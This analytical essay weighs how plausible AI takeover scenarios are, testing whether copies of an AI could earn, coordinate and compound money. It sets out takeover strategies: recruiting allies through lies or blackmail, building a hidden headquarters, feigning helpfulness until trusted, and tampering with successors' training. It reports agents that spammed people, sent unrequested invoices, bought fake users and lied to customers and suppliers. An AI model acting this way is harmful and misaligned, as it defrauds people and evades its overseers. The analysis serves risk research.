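The projection for 2027 comes from *Counting AGIs*, which extends a model by Epoch. These figures are estimates of how many copies of a human-level AI the same computation could run, if training such an AI took no more computation than that. They don't mean that Grok 4 could do a remote worker's job.

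Someone also has to pay for the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million at rental prices. If running copies for the same number of chip-hours costs the same, each of the 160,000 copy-years costs about $3,100. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so they would have to keep paying rent after training ended. Investors could cover the rent for a while, but the copies would eventually have to earn it.

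### If powerful AI comes early

One objection to Karnofsky's argument is that if human-level AI comes early, developers will have less hardware, so there will be fewer copies. The smaller numbers in the table support this objection, and Karnofsky partly concedes it when he says that a later date would only make his figures larger.

A training run 2,000 times smaller would yield fewer copies, but perhaps not 2,000 times fewer. *Counting AGIs* describes a calculation by the researcher Tom Davidson, who assumes that developers increase model size and training data together. A model ten times as large then takes 100 times as much computation to train but only ten times as much to run, so the training hardware can run ten times as many copies. The number of copies therefore grows with the square root of the training computation. If the training run shrinks by a factor of 2,000, the model and the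 computation needed to run it shrink by a factor of about 45, so Karnofsky's 300 million copy-years become about 7 million.

A developer also has far more hardware than it needs for a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which all of OpenAI's chips together could have supplied in about six days. If those chips ran copies as efficiently as xAI's chips trained Grok 4, they could run about 10 million copies at 10^14 operations per second each. Epoch's figures for GPT-5 suggest that running a model is less than half as efficient as training one, which would reduce the number of copies to about 4 million. To run that many, OpenAI would have to stop training new models and serving its customers.

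Epoch AI directly estimated the size of OpenAI's potential AI workforce in 2025. It used OpenAI's hardware and the number of messages its users sent to estimate that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day, then converted this to human workers in two ways. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make GPT-5 equivalent to about 80 million people. But on software tasks, GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do what a person does in a day, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

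Epoch combined these into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Because the interval is so wide, the match with the 7 million copy-years above means little. The estimate also covers only tasks that AIs can already do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. If each worker instead required as much computation as a human brain, which Epoch puts at 10^15 operations per second, the same hardware would support only about 100,000 workers.

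In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects more labour from AI copies. He writes that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run "millions of instances" of it, given the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. His copies work 10 to 100 times faster than humans, while those in the table work at about human speed. His claim therefore implies 10 to 100 times as much labour per copy, though the number of copies is similar to the table's 1.2 million to 12 million copy-years. He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

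AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress, similarly projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about 1 million copies at 50 times human speed, using 6 percent of its computing power.

If human-level AI arrives in the next few years, a leading developer could probably run between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions of copies at human speed. That is comparable to the workforce of a very large company, or perhaps the population of a medium-sized country. Karnofsky says most of what he needs to know is that the AI population is "in the same ballpark" as humanity's, and this one would be too small. To reach that size, the AIs would have to earn a great deal of money, become much more efficient, or wait for humans to build more hardware. Paid work therefore matters more to his argument if human-level AI arrives early than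 it does under his own estimates.

### Whether the copies would act together

Karnofsky supposes from the start that the AIs coordinate. He says little about how, except that they could open email accounts and write to each other. But being able to communicate doesn't give them a reason to cooperate.

Copies of one model share the same weights, so it is reasonable to expect them to behave alike in the same situation. Amodei gives some reasons to doubt that they would share a goal. He agrees that his country of geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, but he disputes the claim that training will inevitably make AIs seek power. That claim assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text. Models also behave differently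 in different circumstances, so a copy that trades bonds and a copy that advises patients might not pursue the same goal.

Amodei still thinks there is a real risk that some AIs will behave in coherent and destructive ways. But if only some do, the argument should count only the copies that share this behaviour, which could be far fewer than the hardware can run.

In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would involve AIs coordinating with each other, for example across different companies. He added that humans would be in great trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons. Money can't do much to help AIs coordinate. An AI could pay a person, but another AI would want money only if it had some use for it.

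### Switching off the servers

Humans could also turn the machines off. Karnofsky accepts that this makes things harder for the AIs, since people who realised what was happening could attack the few places where most of the servers are. He answers that the AIs would first secure an "AI headquarters", a place where they could safely run servers and factories.

They could do so in several ways. A human ally, recruited through promises, lies or blackmail, could buy the site. It would then officially be human property, and the authorities would find it hard to identify as a threat. AIs that only pretended to work for a company could use its servers as their headquarters. If AIs already operated military drones, they might defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government.

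The headquarters would then grow by earning money and recruiting more allies. Karnofsky thinks it could become dangerous enough that humans would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. It could develop weapons and help make robots that the AIs could secretly control. When it was ready, AIs elsewhere would join in. People could switch off the AIs they caught, but they would then lose the use of their own servers and robots, and the headquarters could outproduce them.

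Karnofsky calls all this speculative and offers it as a set of examples. His suggestion that the AIs could keep a huge population in a relatively small space, perhaps underground, can be checked against current hardware. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Spread over a year, that is about 35 megawatts, enough to run 160,000 copies at the computing power Karnofsky assumes for each. At the same efficiency, 300 million copies would need about 70 gigawatts. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, so the copies would fill more than 60 data centres of that size.

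Copies that needed only 10^13 operations per second would fill six or seven, and hardware will be more efficient by 2036. Still, hundreds of millions of copies would be hard to hide in a bunker. A hidden headquarters could more plausibly hold tens of thousands. That might be enough to recruit people and make money, but most of the AIs would remain on machines that humans own and can switch off.

Karnofsky expects people would see some warning signs before a takeover. But he points out that civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs, yet people can go from peace to fighting very quickly when they see a chance to win together.

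### Other AIs on the human side

Karnofsky argues that if AIs in general have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate with each other, what matters is their total number and resources compared with humans, however many companies own them. He therefore doesn't think his scenario is answered by the objection that many companies and governments will have powerful AIs, which might keep each other in check, though he considers it a reasonable objection to many other horror stories about AI.

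This reply works only if nearly all the AIs are hostile, but hardware is currently divided among several developers, so it is easy to imagine that only some of the AIs would be. By Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 28 percent of the computing power used by the five developers Epoch covers, and the largest of the five had less than three times as much as the smallest. If only one developer's AIs turned hostile, their opponents would have more hardware than they did.

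Karnofsky himself used numbers in this way when he spoke to Wiblin and Harris. He described a good outcome in which people use their first human-level AIs for safety research and get the equivalent of thousands of years of research in a few months. Safe AIs would then outnumber dangerous ones and help to stop them. He compared this to the present world, where law-abiding people keep the many evil people in check by outnumbering them. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that several responsible companies could use their AIs to detect and counter rogue ones even if other companies took few precautions.

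Karnofsky has an interest in this outcome, since he joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, as he and his interviewers disclosed. But it follows from his original argument, because if a large number of human-level AIs is enough to defeat humanity, a larger number on the human side should be able to prevent that. How much earnings add to a takeover would then depend on which AIs earn the most, and most earnings would go to the companies whose AIs customers trusted.

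### Doing nothing and waiting

In 2025, Karnofsky also described what he would do if he were an early AI that wanted to take over but was only about as capable as a human. He said that everyone, including him, was "just making stuff up" on this subject.

He first proposed that the AI do nothing wrong, be as helpful, harmless and honest as possible, and wait. People would come to trust it, have it write everyone's code and put it in charge of more and more, and they would keep making AI more powerful without encouragement. By the time the AI acted, it would have nearly everything it needed. Safety researchers would be in an almost impossible position, because they would have no bad behaviour to find.

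An AI that followed this strategy would do only honest paid work, and all its earnings would go to its operator. It would get its power from the jobs people gave it, so it would never need starting capital, a secret bank account or a team of allies. A secret account or allies could expose it. In the 2022 essay, AIs also mostly behaved themselves while their numbers grew, but they had to acquire a headquarters before they could win, which AIs following this strategy might never have to do.

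Wiblin objected that a newer model might replace the AI before its chance came, and might not share its goals. Karnofsky agreed that this could give the AI a deadline. It might then try to interfere with its successors' training to make them more like itself, or at least more willing to make deals with it. He thought humans should worry most about this kind of interference. With a deadline, the AI might also seek a small, safe centre of power where nobody would bother it and from which it could bargain with other AIs.

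An AI that needed to break the rules could prepare an excuse by befriending people and telling them how unfairly its owners treated it. One complaint Karnofsky suggested was that AIs have no private property.

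## How well AI systems earn money today

Tegmark and Karnofsky both assume that an AI could earn money, but in markets where earning is unusually simple. A freelancer normally must find clients, do the work well enough to get paid, and keep the business going. In Tegmark's story, Mechanical Turk supplied the customers, and the Omegas, the human team behind the AI, ran the business. Karnofsky's traders don't need customers. An AI that sold illustrations or software on its own would have to do everything a freelancer does, and current systems are much better at doing the work than at selling it.

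In an early study of AI agents, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an AI could keep itself running and spread without human help. It would have to make money (for example by freelancing or cybercrime), buy computing power, install itself on new machines, and change its approach when something failed. They tested four agents, built on GPT-4 and an early Claude model, on 12 tasks that they considered easier than doing all this. None of the tasks was paid work, though one was to set up a Bitcoin wallet.

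The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often couldn't open an email account. One agent was asked to trick a student volunteer into revealing a password, but it based its email on research about another person with the same name.

### Doing the work

AI systems can now do some freelance projects from start to finish. The best evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test that the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched in October 2025.

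For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected projects mostly from experienced freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. The freelancers sold them samples of past work for an average of $41 each. After several rounds of checking, the researchers kept 240 projects, each with a brief, any files the freelancer had needed, and the finished product. One project was a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another was a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The projects were worth $143,991 in total and had taken professionals more than 6,000 hours. The median cost was $200, and the median time was 11.5 hours.

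An AI receives the brief and the files and has to return a finished product. Three judges compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which most judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The judges agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but they spent only about 11 minutes on each comparison, so they may have missed faults that a client would find.

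At launch, the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. The judges called nearly half of the work they examined poor quality, and more than a third of it was incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. About a sixth of the submissions had corrupted or empty files. Many failures happened because the agents couldn't check their own work, especially when this meant looking at a building from several sides or playing a game. The agents did best at jobs such as making sound effects, designing logos and writing reports.

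The six projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 in total, or about $287 each, while the average for the whole collection was about $600. Manus therefore completed 2.5 percent of the projects but would have earned only 1.2 percent of the money.

Scores have risen quickly since then. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By November 10, its successor, Fable 5.2, had reached 41.3 percent, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), a Dutch news report on the latest ranking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same score for the model running at high effort.

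| Model | Score reported | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

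Fable 5 has two published scores. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported 16.1 percent in early July. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this score covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the researchers could evaluate the rest. The first score corresponds to 35 successes out of 218, and the later score of 15.8 percent corresponds to 38 out of 240, so the researchers probably evaluated the other 22 projects afterwards and found three more successes.

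The agents also had more resources in 2026. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that computing was originally limited to $30 per project. In July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. An AI supporting itself would have to cover its computing costs from its earnings. Each agent had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI criticised its work as a demanding client would so that it could make corrections. These changes must account for some of the improvement, though an AI working for money could use the same methods.

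The Center for AI Safety says the best score is doubling every three months, which fits the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in just over a year. The score can double only once more, since it can't exceed 100 percent.

At the average price, the 99 projects that Fable 5.2 completed would be worth about $59,000. If they were as cheap as the ones Manus completed, they would be worth about $28,000. Either sum would cover most or all of the starting capital in Tegmark's story, which is roughly $18,000 to $42,000 based on his timetable. But human freelancers had already won those 99 contracts.

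### Choosing the right jobs

A freelancer can turn down jobs, so an AI could support itself despite a low automation rate if it knew in advance which jobs it could do. Predicting this is harder than it sounds.

The Center for AI Safety found that AI success rates don't fall as the time a human needs for a project goes up, so an AI copy can't improve its chances simply by avoiding long projects. Current models can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finish in minutes some art and coding projects that would take a person hours.

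Another possibility is to do the work first and deliver only what looks good enough. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that could have done this screening. It opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The researchers adjusted it until its overall pass rate on older models' work matched the human judges', then tried it on newer models. It accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, while humans accepted 6.25 percent. Even if the AI judge recognised every good project, only 35 percent of the projects it passed would satisfy a client (6.25/17.9 ≈ 0.35). For Opus 4.8 the figure is 44 percent. An AI freelancer relying on this judge would disappoint most of its clients, a serious problem on a site where clients leave reviews.

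Some bad work also looks good at first. One project included pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for it, but this wouldn't have been honest paid work.

### From projects to whole jobs

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests for Epoch AI. They concluded that even very high scores wouldn't show that AI can do whole jobs. So a score of 41 percent doesn't mean that AI can do 41 percent of remote work.

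Their main reason is that the tasks are well defined and self-contained. The AI gets one set of instructions and delivers its work once. On the Remote Labor Index, it also gets all the information it needs and nothing else. An employee usually has to find the relevant files among many others, ask what the client really wants, respond to feedback, and keep the company's policies in mind. Brand and Burnham expect AI that does well on these tests to change people's jobs rather than replace them. Workers would spend less time doing tasks and more time delegating them to AI and checking the results, as programmers have begun to do.

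The results also depend heavily on which work a test includes. In February 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4 percent, while the best AI matched or beat professionals on 74 percent of the tasks in GDPval, an OpenAI test of mostly research and writing. The Remote Labor Index contains much more video and design, partly because judges have to be able to see or hear the result. It covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and excludes projects that required teamwork or contact with the client.

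Brand and Burnham also found reasons to think the early scores were too low. Agents in the first round had only an hour for each project and very little of the software they needed. Some professional programs, including Photoshop, didn't work on their computers.

These objections matter less for starting capital than for predictions about employment. An AI that needs its first few thousand dollars doesn't have to replace an employee, because small, separate projects can bring in enough. Brand and Burnham themselves think tidy instructions are more realistic for freelancing than for office work. The lack of client contact is a bigger gap, because somebody has to win the job and agree on what it involves.

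Newer models still have trouble with ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even Fable 5.2, which had done well on freelance projects.

### Finding customers

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an experiment in which an AI agent had to find its own clients, whereas the Remote Labor Index provides them. Bottleneck Labs is a small company reporting on its own experiments, which is a reason for some caution about its results.

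The company gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a computer, $350, and an iPhone app called GutCheck that already had 61 users. It named the agent Saul, told it to grow the business as much as possible, and let it work for 24 hours. At the end, the app had 66 users and no new revenue.

Saul was good at working on the app's code but couldn't publicize the app. Bot detectors and its trouble using web browsers kept it from posting on sites such as Reddit, and login errors stopped it from buying ads from Apple and Meta. It also lost three hours because it didn't notice that a browser had used up the computer's memory. The bank's system for issuing payment cards was broken, so not all of the problems were the model's fault.

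Saul had more luck when it asked a person for help, and it gained a human ally in a small and harmless way. It wrote to Jeffrey Roberts, who runs a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, and asked whether it could mention the app on the group's forum. Roberts agreed, and when the forum's bot check blocked Saul, he agreed to post the message himself.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports on a larger experiment in which seven models each received $300 and had 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They started without a product, but the company had already set up bank accounts, a payment service and email addresses for them.

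Together, the agents sent 2,797 emails and bought advertisements that appeared 76 times. They attracted 11 real visitors and no customers. The only payment was $5 that xAI's Grok 4.5 paid itself. The agents spent about $360 of their $2,100, and computing cost another $2,800 or so. Nearly all the agents chose to wait most of the time, and Meta's Muse paused for more than 40 hours in a row.

Some of the business ideas were sensible. GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair a company's web page within 48 hours, but got no replies to its first 20 messages. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 built a service called CodeProbe, which checked publicly available software for problems. One programmer agreed to mention the service in return for a free report on his project, and wrote online that he found it useful. This shows that the work had some value to him, but not that he would have paid for it.

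A person with $300, no reputation and only three days might not have found a customer either. The experiment also took place in August 2026, before the release of Fable 5.2, and one run per model is too few to show which model is best at business. But seven capable models working at the same time made no sales, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI could easily start earning as soon as it had an internet connection.

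Newer models may do better. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments were planning, before bidding opened. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues, and also prepared prices and a marketing plan. This looks like a more promising business than CodeProbe, but Mollick wrote just after the model came out, too early to know whether equipment sellers would pay.

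### Pip's first commission

One agent did find a paying customer honestly. In September 2026, the philosopher Henry Shevlin, who works on AI ethics, received an email from Pip. According to the Czech site SMARTmania, Pip introduced itself as an AI agent about 12 days old and said it was looking for small paid jobs rather than help. It offered portraits, illustrations, voice recordings and web research, and asked Shevlin where it might find customers.

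Pip runs on iLands, a platform where each agent has its own goals and a budget of tokens for computing. An agent that runs out of tokens enters a state called Deep Rest, which preserves its memory until it or somebody else adds more. Pip wrote that it had enough tokens for about two and a half months.

Shevlin found the email strange but charming, and paid Pip $50 to write two pages about what it had done so far and how it saw itself. No human freelancer could have taken this commission, because Shevlin studies machine minds and was paying for an AI's account of itself. Pip had chosen a suitable customer, but there can't be many people who would pay for this, and most of them probably wouldn't pay twice. The case shows that an AI can get work without hiding what it is, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people would buy Pip's illustrations.

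People can already get AI illustrations directly from developers such as OpenAI or Google, often for very little money. The Omegas avoided this problem by hiding their AI.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, found that demand for freelance work was shifting as AI use grew, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI has an interest in good news about AI and employment, but if the finding is right, clients will still pay for someone to manage the AI for them. An AI agent would have to convince those clients that it could do the managing too. So far, there is much stronger evidence that AI can do paid work than that it can get clients to pay for it.

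### Keeping a shop open

Anthropic and Andon Labs have kept AI-run businesses going for longer, in places where customers come to the AI. In Project Vend, which began in spring 2025, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month.

The agent's business lost money, falling in value from about $1,000 to less than $800, by Anthropic's account. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. Staff talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

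In December 2025, Anthropic reported that newer models with better tools had mostly stopped losing money, and that the project had expanded to New York and London. Part of the improvement came from making the agent follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Staff could still persuade it to agree to bad deals.

Andon Labs also runs a simulated business called Vending-Bench. In the original version, from February 2025, an AI started with $500 and managed a vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with more than $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it ended with $844. But the model's results varied greatly from run to run. In one run, it treated the machine's $2 daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in a later version that simulates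 a whole year.

These results suggest that AI can run a simple shop for months, at least with people nearby to restock it and fix problems. The simulated profits are less informative about real ones, because simulated customers arrive automatically and don't try to negotiate discounts.

### Trading without customers

Some models have also tried trading, Karnofsky's main example of how AIs could make money. In October 2025, the start-up Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in a public contest called Alpha Arena. After about two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22 percent and a DeepSeek model about 5 percent. The other four, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, lost between 30 and 63 percent. Altogether, the six models turned $60,000 into about $43,000.

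Qwen's gain doesn't show that it could reliably earn money by trading. If six traders make large bets in a volatile market, one will often finish well ahead by luck. Telling skill from luck would take a much longer contest. These models are also more than a year old now, so the losses are weak evidence about what newer models could do, especially with the data and fast connections that professional firms use.

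Still, the contest shows that an AI trading to raise starting capital can lose the money it needs to continue. GPT-5 finished with less than $4,000 and would have needed a profit of more than 150 percent to get back to $10,000. By contrast, a freelancer who does a bad job loses some time and perhaps a client.

### From selling to spam

Several of the agents in the Bottleneck Labs experiments started with honest offers and became less honest when nobody bought anything.

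Grok 4.5 set up a service for rewriting résumés. It collected the email addresses of people looking for work on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and offered them a free check and a paid rewrite. Some told it to stop, and one complained on the forum about getting roughly three emails a day.

Qwen 3.8 began by sending software owners free reports on their code. When it reached its email provider's limit, it paid for a second provider, which soon blocked it as well. It then switched to the payment company Stripe, which emails invoices on its users' behalf, and sent 50 of them for between $49 and $599 each. The invoices charged strangers for a detailed report that they hadn't ordered and that Qwen hadn't produced.

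The invoices came to $12,350. Grok also sent invoices, for $81, bringing the total to $12,431. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

Qwen's written reasoning considers whether an unsolicited invoice was too aggressive and concludes that it was "a legitimate sales action." The invoice seems to have been meant at least as much to get around the email limits as to bring in money.

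In the earlier experiment, Bottleneck Labs saw GPT-5.6 Sol try to improve its figures by buying users. Near the end of the 24 hours, the agent spent $99.50 on a campaign to recruit 50 testers and reward them for paying for the app, so any sales to them would have returned the business's own money. It also sent many emails to earlier testers, and changed the price six times in the last 12 hours before making the app free.

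Andon Labs saw something similar in its simulation. Opus 4.6 made its $8,000 partly by promising customers refunds that it didn't send and by lying to suppliers to get better prices. It also tried to organise a price-fixing agreement when competing against other models. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Unlike the people who received Qwen's invoices, its customers were simulated, and it may have realised this.

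The instructions probably explain part of this behaviour, since they set a goal of money or growth and no limits on how to reach it. The short deadlines probably contributed too, because an agent that will stop working in three days has little use for a good reputation. Sending one more email also takes an agent almost no effort. Pip, by contrast, had enough money for more than two months, so it could write a polite email to a well-chosen person and wait for an answer. One case isn't enough to show that the money made the difference, but if it did, an AI with savings would be more likely to sell honestly than one that had to pay for its servers by the end of the week.

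## Whether earnings can compound

In both Tegmark's story and Karnofsky's argument, AIs spend what they earn on computing power, which lets them earn more. Their earnings can compound only if each round of work brings in more than it costs and customers keep buying as the sums grow.

### Breaking even

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that gets and spends the resources it needs to keep running, without ongoing human participation. It funds itself over a given period, such as a week, if

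expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + retries.

The agent's costs are inference (running the model), cloud (rented servers and storage), transaction fees (moving cryptocurrency), and retries (money wasted on failed attempts).

A freelancer has other costs too. In the third quarter of 2026, clients spent $914 million through the freelance marketplace Upwork, which reported revenue of $186 million, about a fifth of that (Upwork, 2026). Some of this revenue comes from clients rather than freelancers, but a marketplace's cut would probably still cost an agent much more than cryptocurrency fees. The agent would also have to pay for writing proposals that nobody accepts.

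Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents can support themselves for long. They relied partly on an early score of 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which newer models have far surpassed. But their complaint that tests rarely measure revenue and costs together still holds. Bottleneck Labs did track both in its experiment, and the seven agents used about $2,800 of computing without finding a customer.

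The builder of one agent that Qu and colleagues mention reported on LinkedIn that the agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. The developer MiniMax says its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour, which comes to about $168 for a week of continuous work. An agent with that income and running cost would have about $32 left for everything else.

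### A worked example

The projects on the Remote Labor Index are worth about $600 each on average. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent of them in July 2026, so an average attempt would bring in about $95. The model could spend up to $150 on each project, and if it had spent the full amount every time, it would have lost about $55 per attempt.

But the actual cost was probably lower than $150, because the Center for AI Safety set that limit high enough that most projects would finish without reaching it. Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3 percent in November, would bring in about $248 per attempt at the same average price.

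These revenue figures may be too high, because AI may succeed mainly on cheaper projects. The six projects that the agent Manus completed in 2025 were worth about $287 each, so the table gives results for both prices.

| Model | Revenue per attempt at $600 a project | At $287 a project |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (15.8%) | $95 | $45 |
| Fable 5.2 (41.3%) | $248 | $119 |

Fable 5.2 charges $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the newsletter thezvi. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour of human work. A project on the index takes a person 29 hours on average, so at that rate Fable 5.2 might use 3 million to 29 million tokens on it. The low end would cost about $23 if nearly all the tokens were input, and the high end more than $1,100 if nearly all were output. All four revenue figures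 fall inside this range, so we can't tell from them whether Fable 5.2 would make a profit.

Choosing jobs well would help. If Fable 5 could identify and skip half of the projects without losing any of its 38 successes, it would succeed on 38 of 120 attempts, or 32 percent. Each attempt would then bring in $190 at the average price, which is above the $150 limit. But AI systems aren't good at telling in advance which jobs they can do, or even at recognising afterwards which ones they have done well.

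A small agent could also run out of money through bad luck. Suppose it has $1,500 and each attempt costs $150. If each attempt independently has a 15.8 percent chance of success, the chance that the first ten all fail is about 18 percent (0.842^10 ≈ 0.18). The agent would then be broke, even if customers paid enough to make the work very profitable on average. At a success rate of 41.3 percent, the chance of ten straight failures falls to about 0.5 percent.

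Qu and colleagues answer the objection that self-funding is too hard by arguing that an agent doesn't have to be profitable at everything, or all the time, and that one narrow kind of work might be enough. This seems right for an agent that only needs to keep running, but one trying to grow may soon run out of customers for its specialty.

### The growth rule

If an AI reinvests everything it earns, each cycle multiplies its capital by the price of its work divided by the cost of producing it. After *n* cycles, starting capital *K* has become *K* × (price/cost)^*n*. A cycle lasts from when the AI pays for computing until the customer pays for the work.

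The table's first row matches the Omega Team's crowdwork, and the last describes a business that makes a 5 percent profit on its costs every 30 days.

| Price divided by cost | Length of cycle | Growth | Time to turn $10,000 into $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 hours | 8-fold a day | 5 or 6 days |
| 2 | 30 days | 4,600-fold a year | 16 months |
| 1.2 | 30 days | 9-fold a year | 5 years |
| 1.05 | 30 days | 1.8-fold a year | 19 years |

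A 5 percent profit reinvested every day would multiply money by more than four in a month, while a 100 percent monthly profit would double it.

An AI with a ratio of exactly 1 can stay in business indefinitely but cannot grow. Below 1, it loses money faster the more it works. Even the slowest business in the table would be a good investment for a person, but 19 years is a long time for an AI that has to hide or that might be obsolete within months.

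The rule also assumes that the ratio stays the same however much the AI sells. The ratio would probably fall as sales grew, because rivals would cut their prices and the AI would use up the best opportunities.

### When everyone can sell the same labour

Suppose an AI sells a translation for $100 that costs $2 to produce. If the model is available to everyone, another seller can use it to offer the same translation for $50, and a third can offer it for $20. Customers can also use the model themselves. The price keeps falling until it is close to the cost of computing. The AI then earns about $1 for every $1 it spends, so its money stops growing.

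By the earlier figures, competition could remove most of an AI's income. Running one copy for a year would cost about $3,100 with the computing power Karnofsky assumes. Freelancers on the Remote Labor Index earned about $21 an hour. At that rate, a copy that did equally good work at human speed, day and night, would earn about $182,000 a year, almost 60 times its running cost. With enough competition, its income would fall towards $3,100.

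Prices on freelance sites have started to fall, but not nearly that far. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms, reports that Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90 percent in a year, while average income per contract fell 13 percent. Together, these figures mean that total spending on this work grew by about 65 percent, because demand grew faster than competition lowered prices.

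In other categories, the jobs themselves have been disappearing. Huxiu cites a count of more than 2.2 million Upwork listings, in which writing jobs fell 32 percent and translation jobs 20 percent in 2025. Many clients who used to pay for small jobs can now do them with ChatGPT. Entry-level jobs, which an AI freelancer with no reviews would be most likely to get, fell 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 percent for the whole market.

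Some evidence suggests that clients now care more about price. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, demand fell by about 7 percent after ChatGPT appeared. Education, work history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, and the freelancer's hourly rate became a better one. This could help an AI without a reputation find work, but it would be hired for its low rate, which would leave less profit to reinvest.

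### Ways to keep a margin

An AI can charge more than its computing costs if nobody else can offer the same work. Prometheus has this advantage because the Omegas keep it secret. A developer with an unreleased model could have the same advantage, as long as its rivals didn't build something equally good.

A copy can also earn money by being better than the competition, as long as its lead lasts. Models from OpenAI and Google had beaten Fable 5's July score by November 10, according to the ranking published by Welingelichte Kringen, but by then Fable 5.2 was far ahead of them and could do many jobs that no rival could. However, Anthropic sells access to Fable 5.2, so an escaped copy that went into business would have to compete with its own developer.

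An AI can also keep a profit margin by stealing computing power. Because it pays nothing for its hardware, it makes a profit at almost any price and can undercut everyone. But its earnings don't compound. If it spends its profits on rented machines, it pays as much for them as everyone else does and earns as little from them, so the new copies only break even. Its income from the stolen machines continues, but grows only if it steals more of them.

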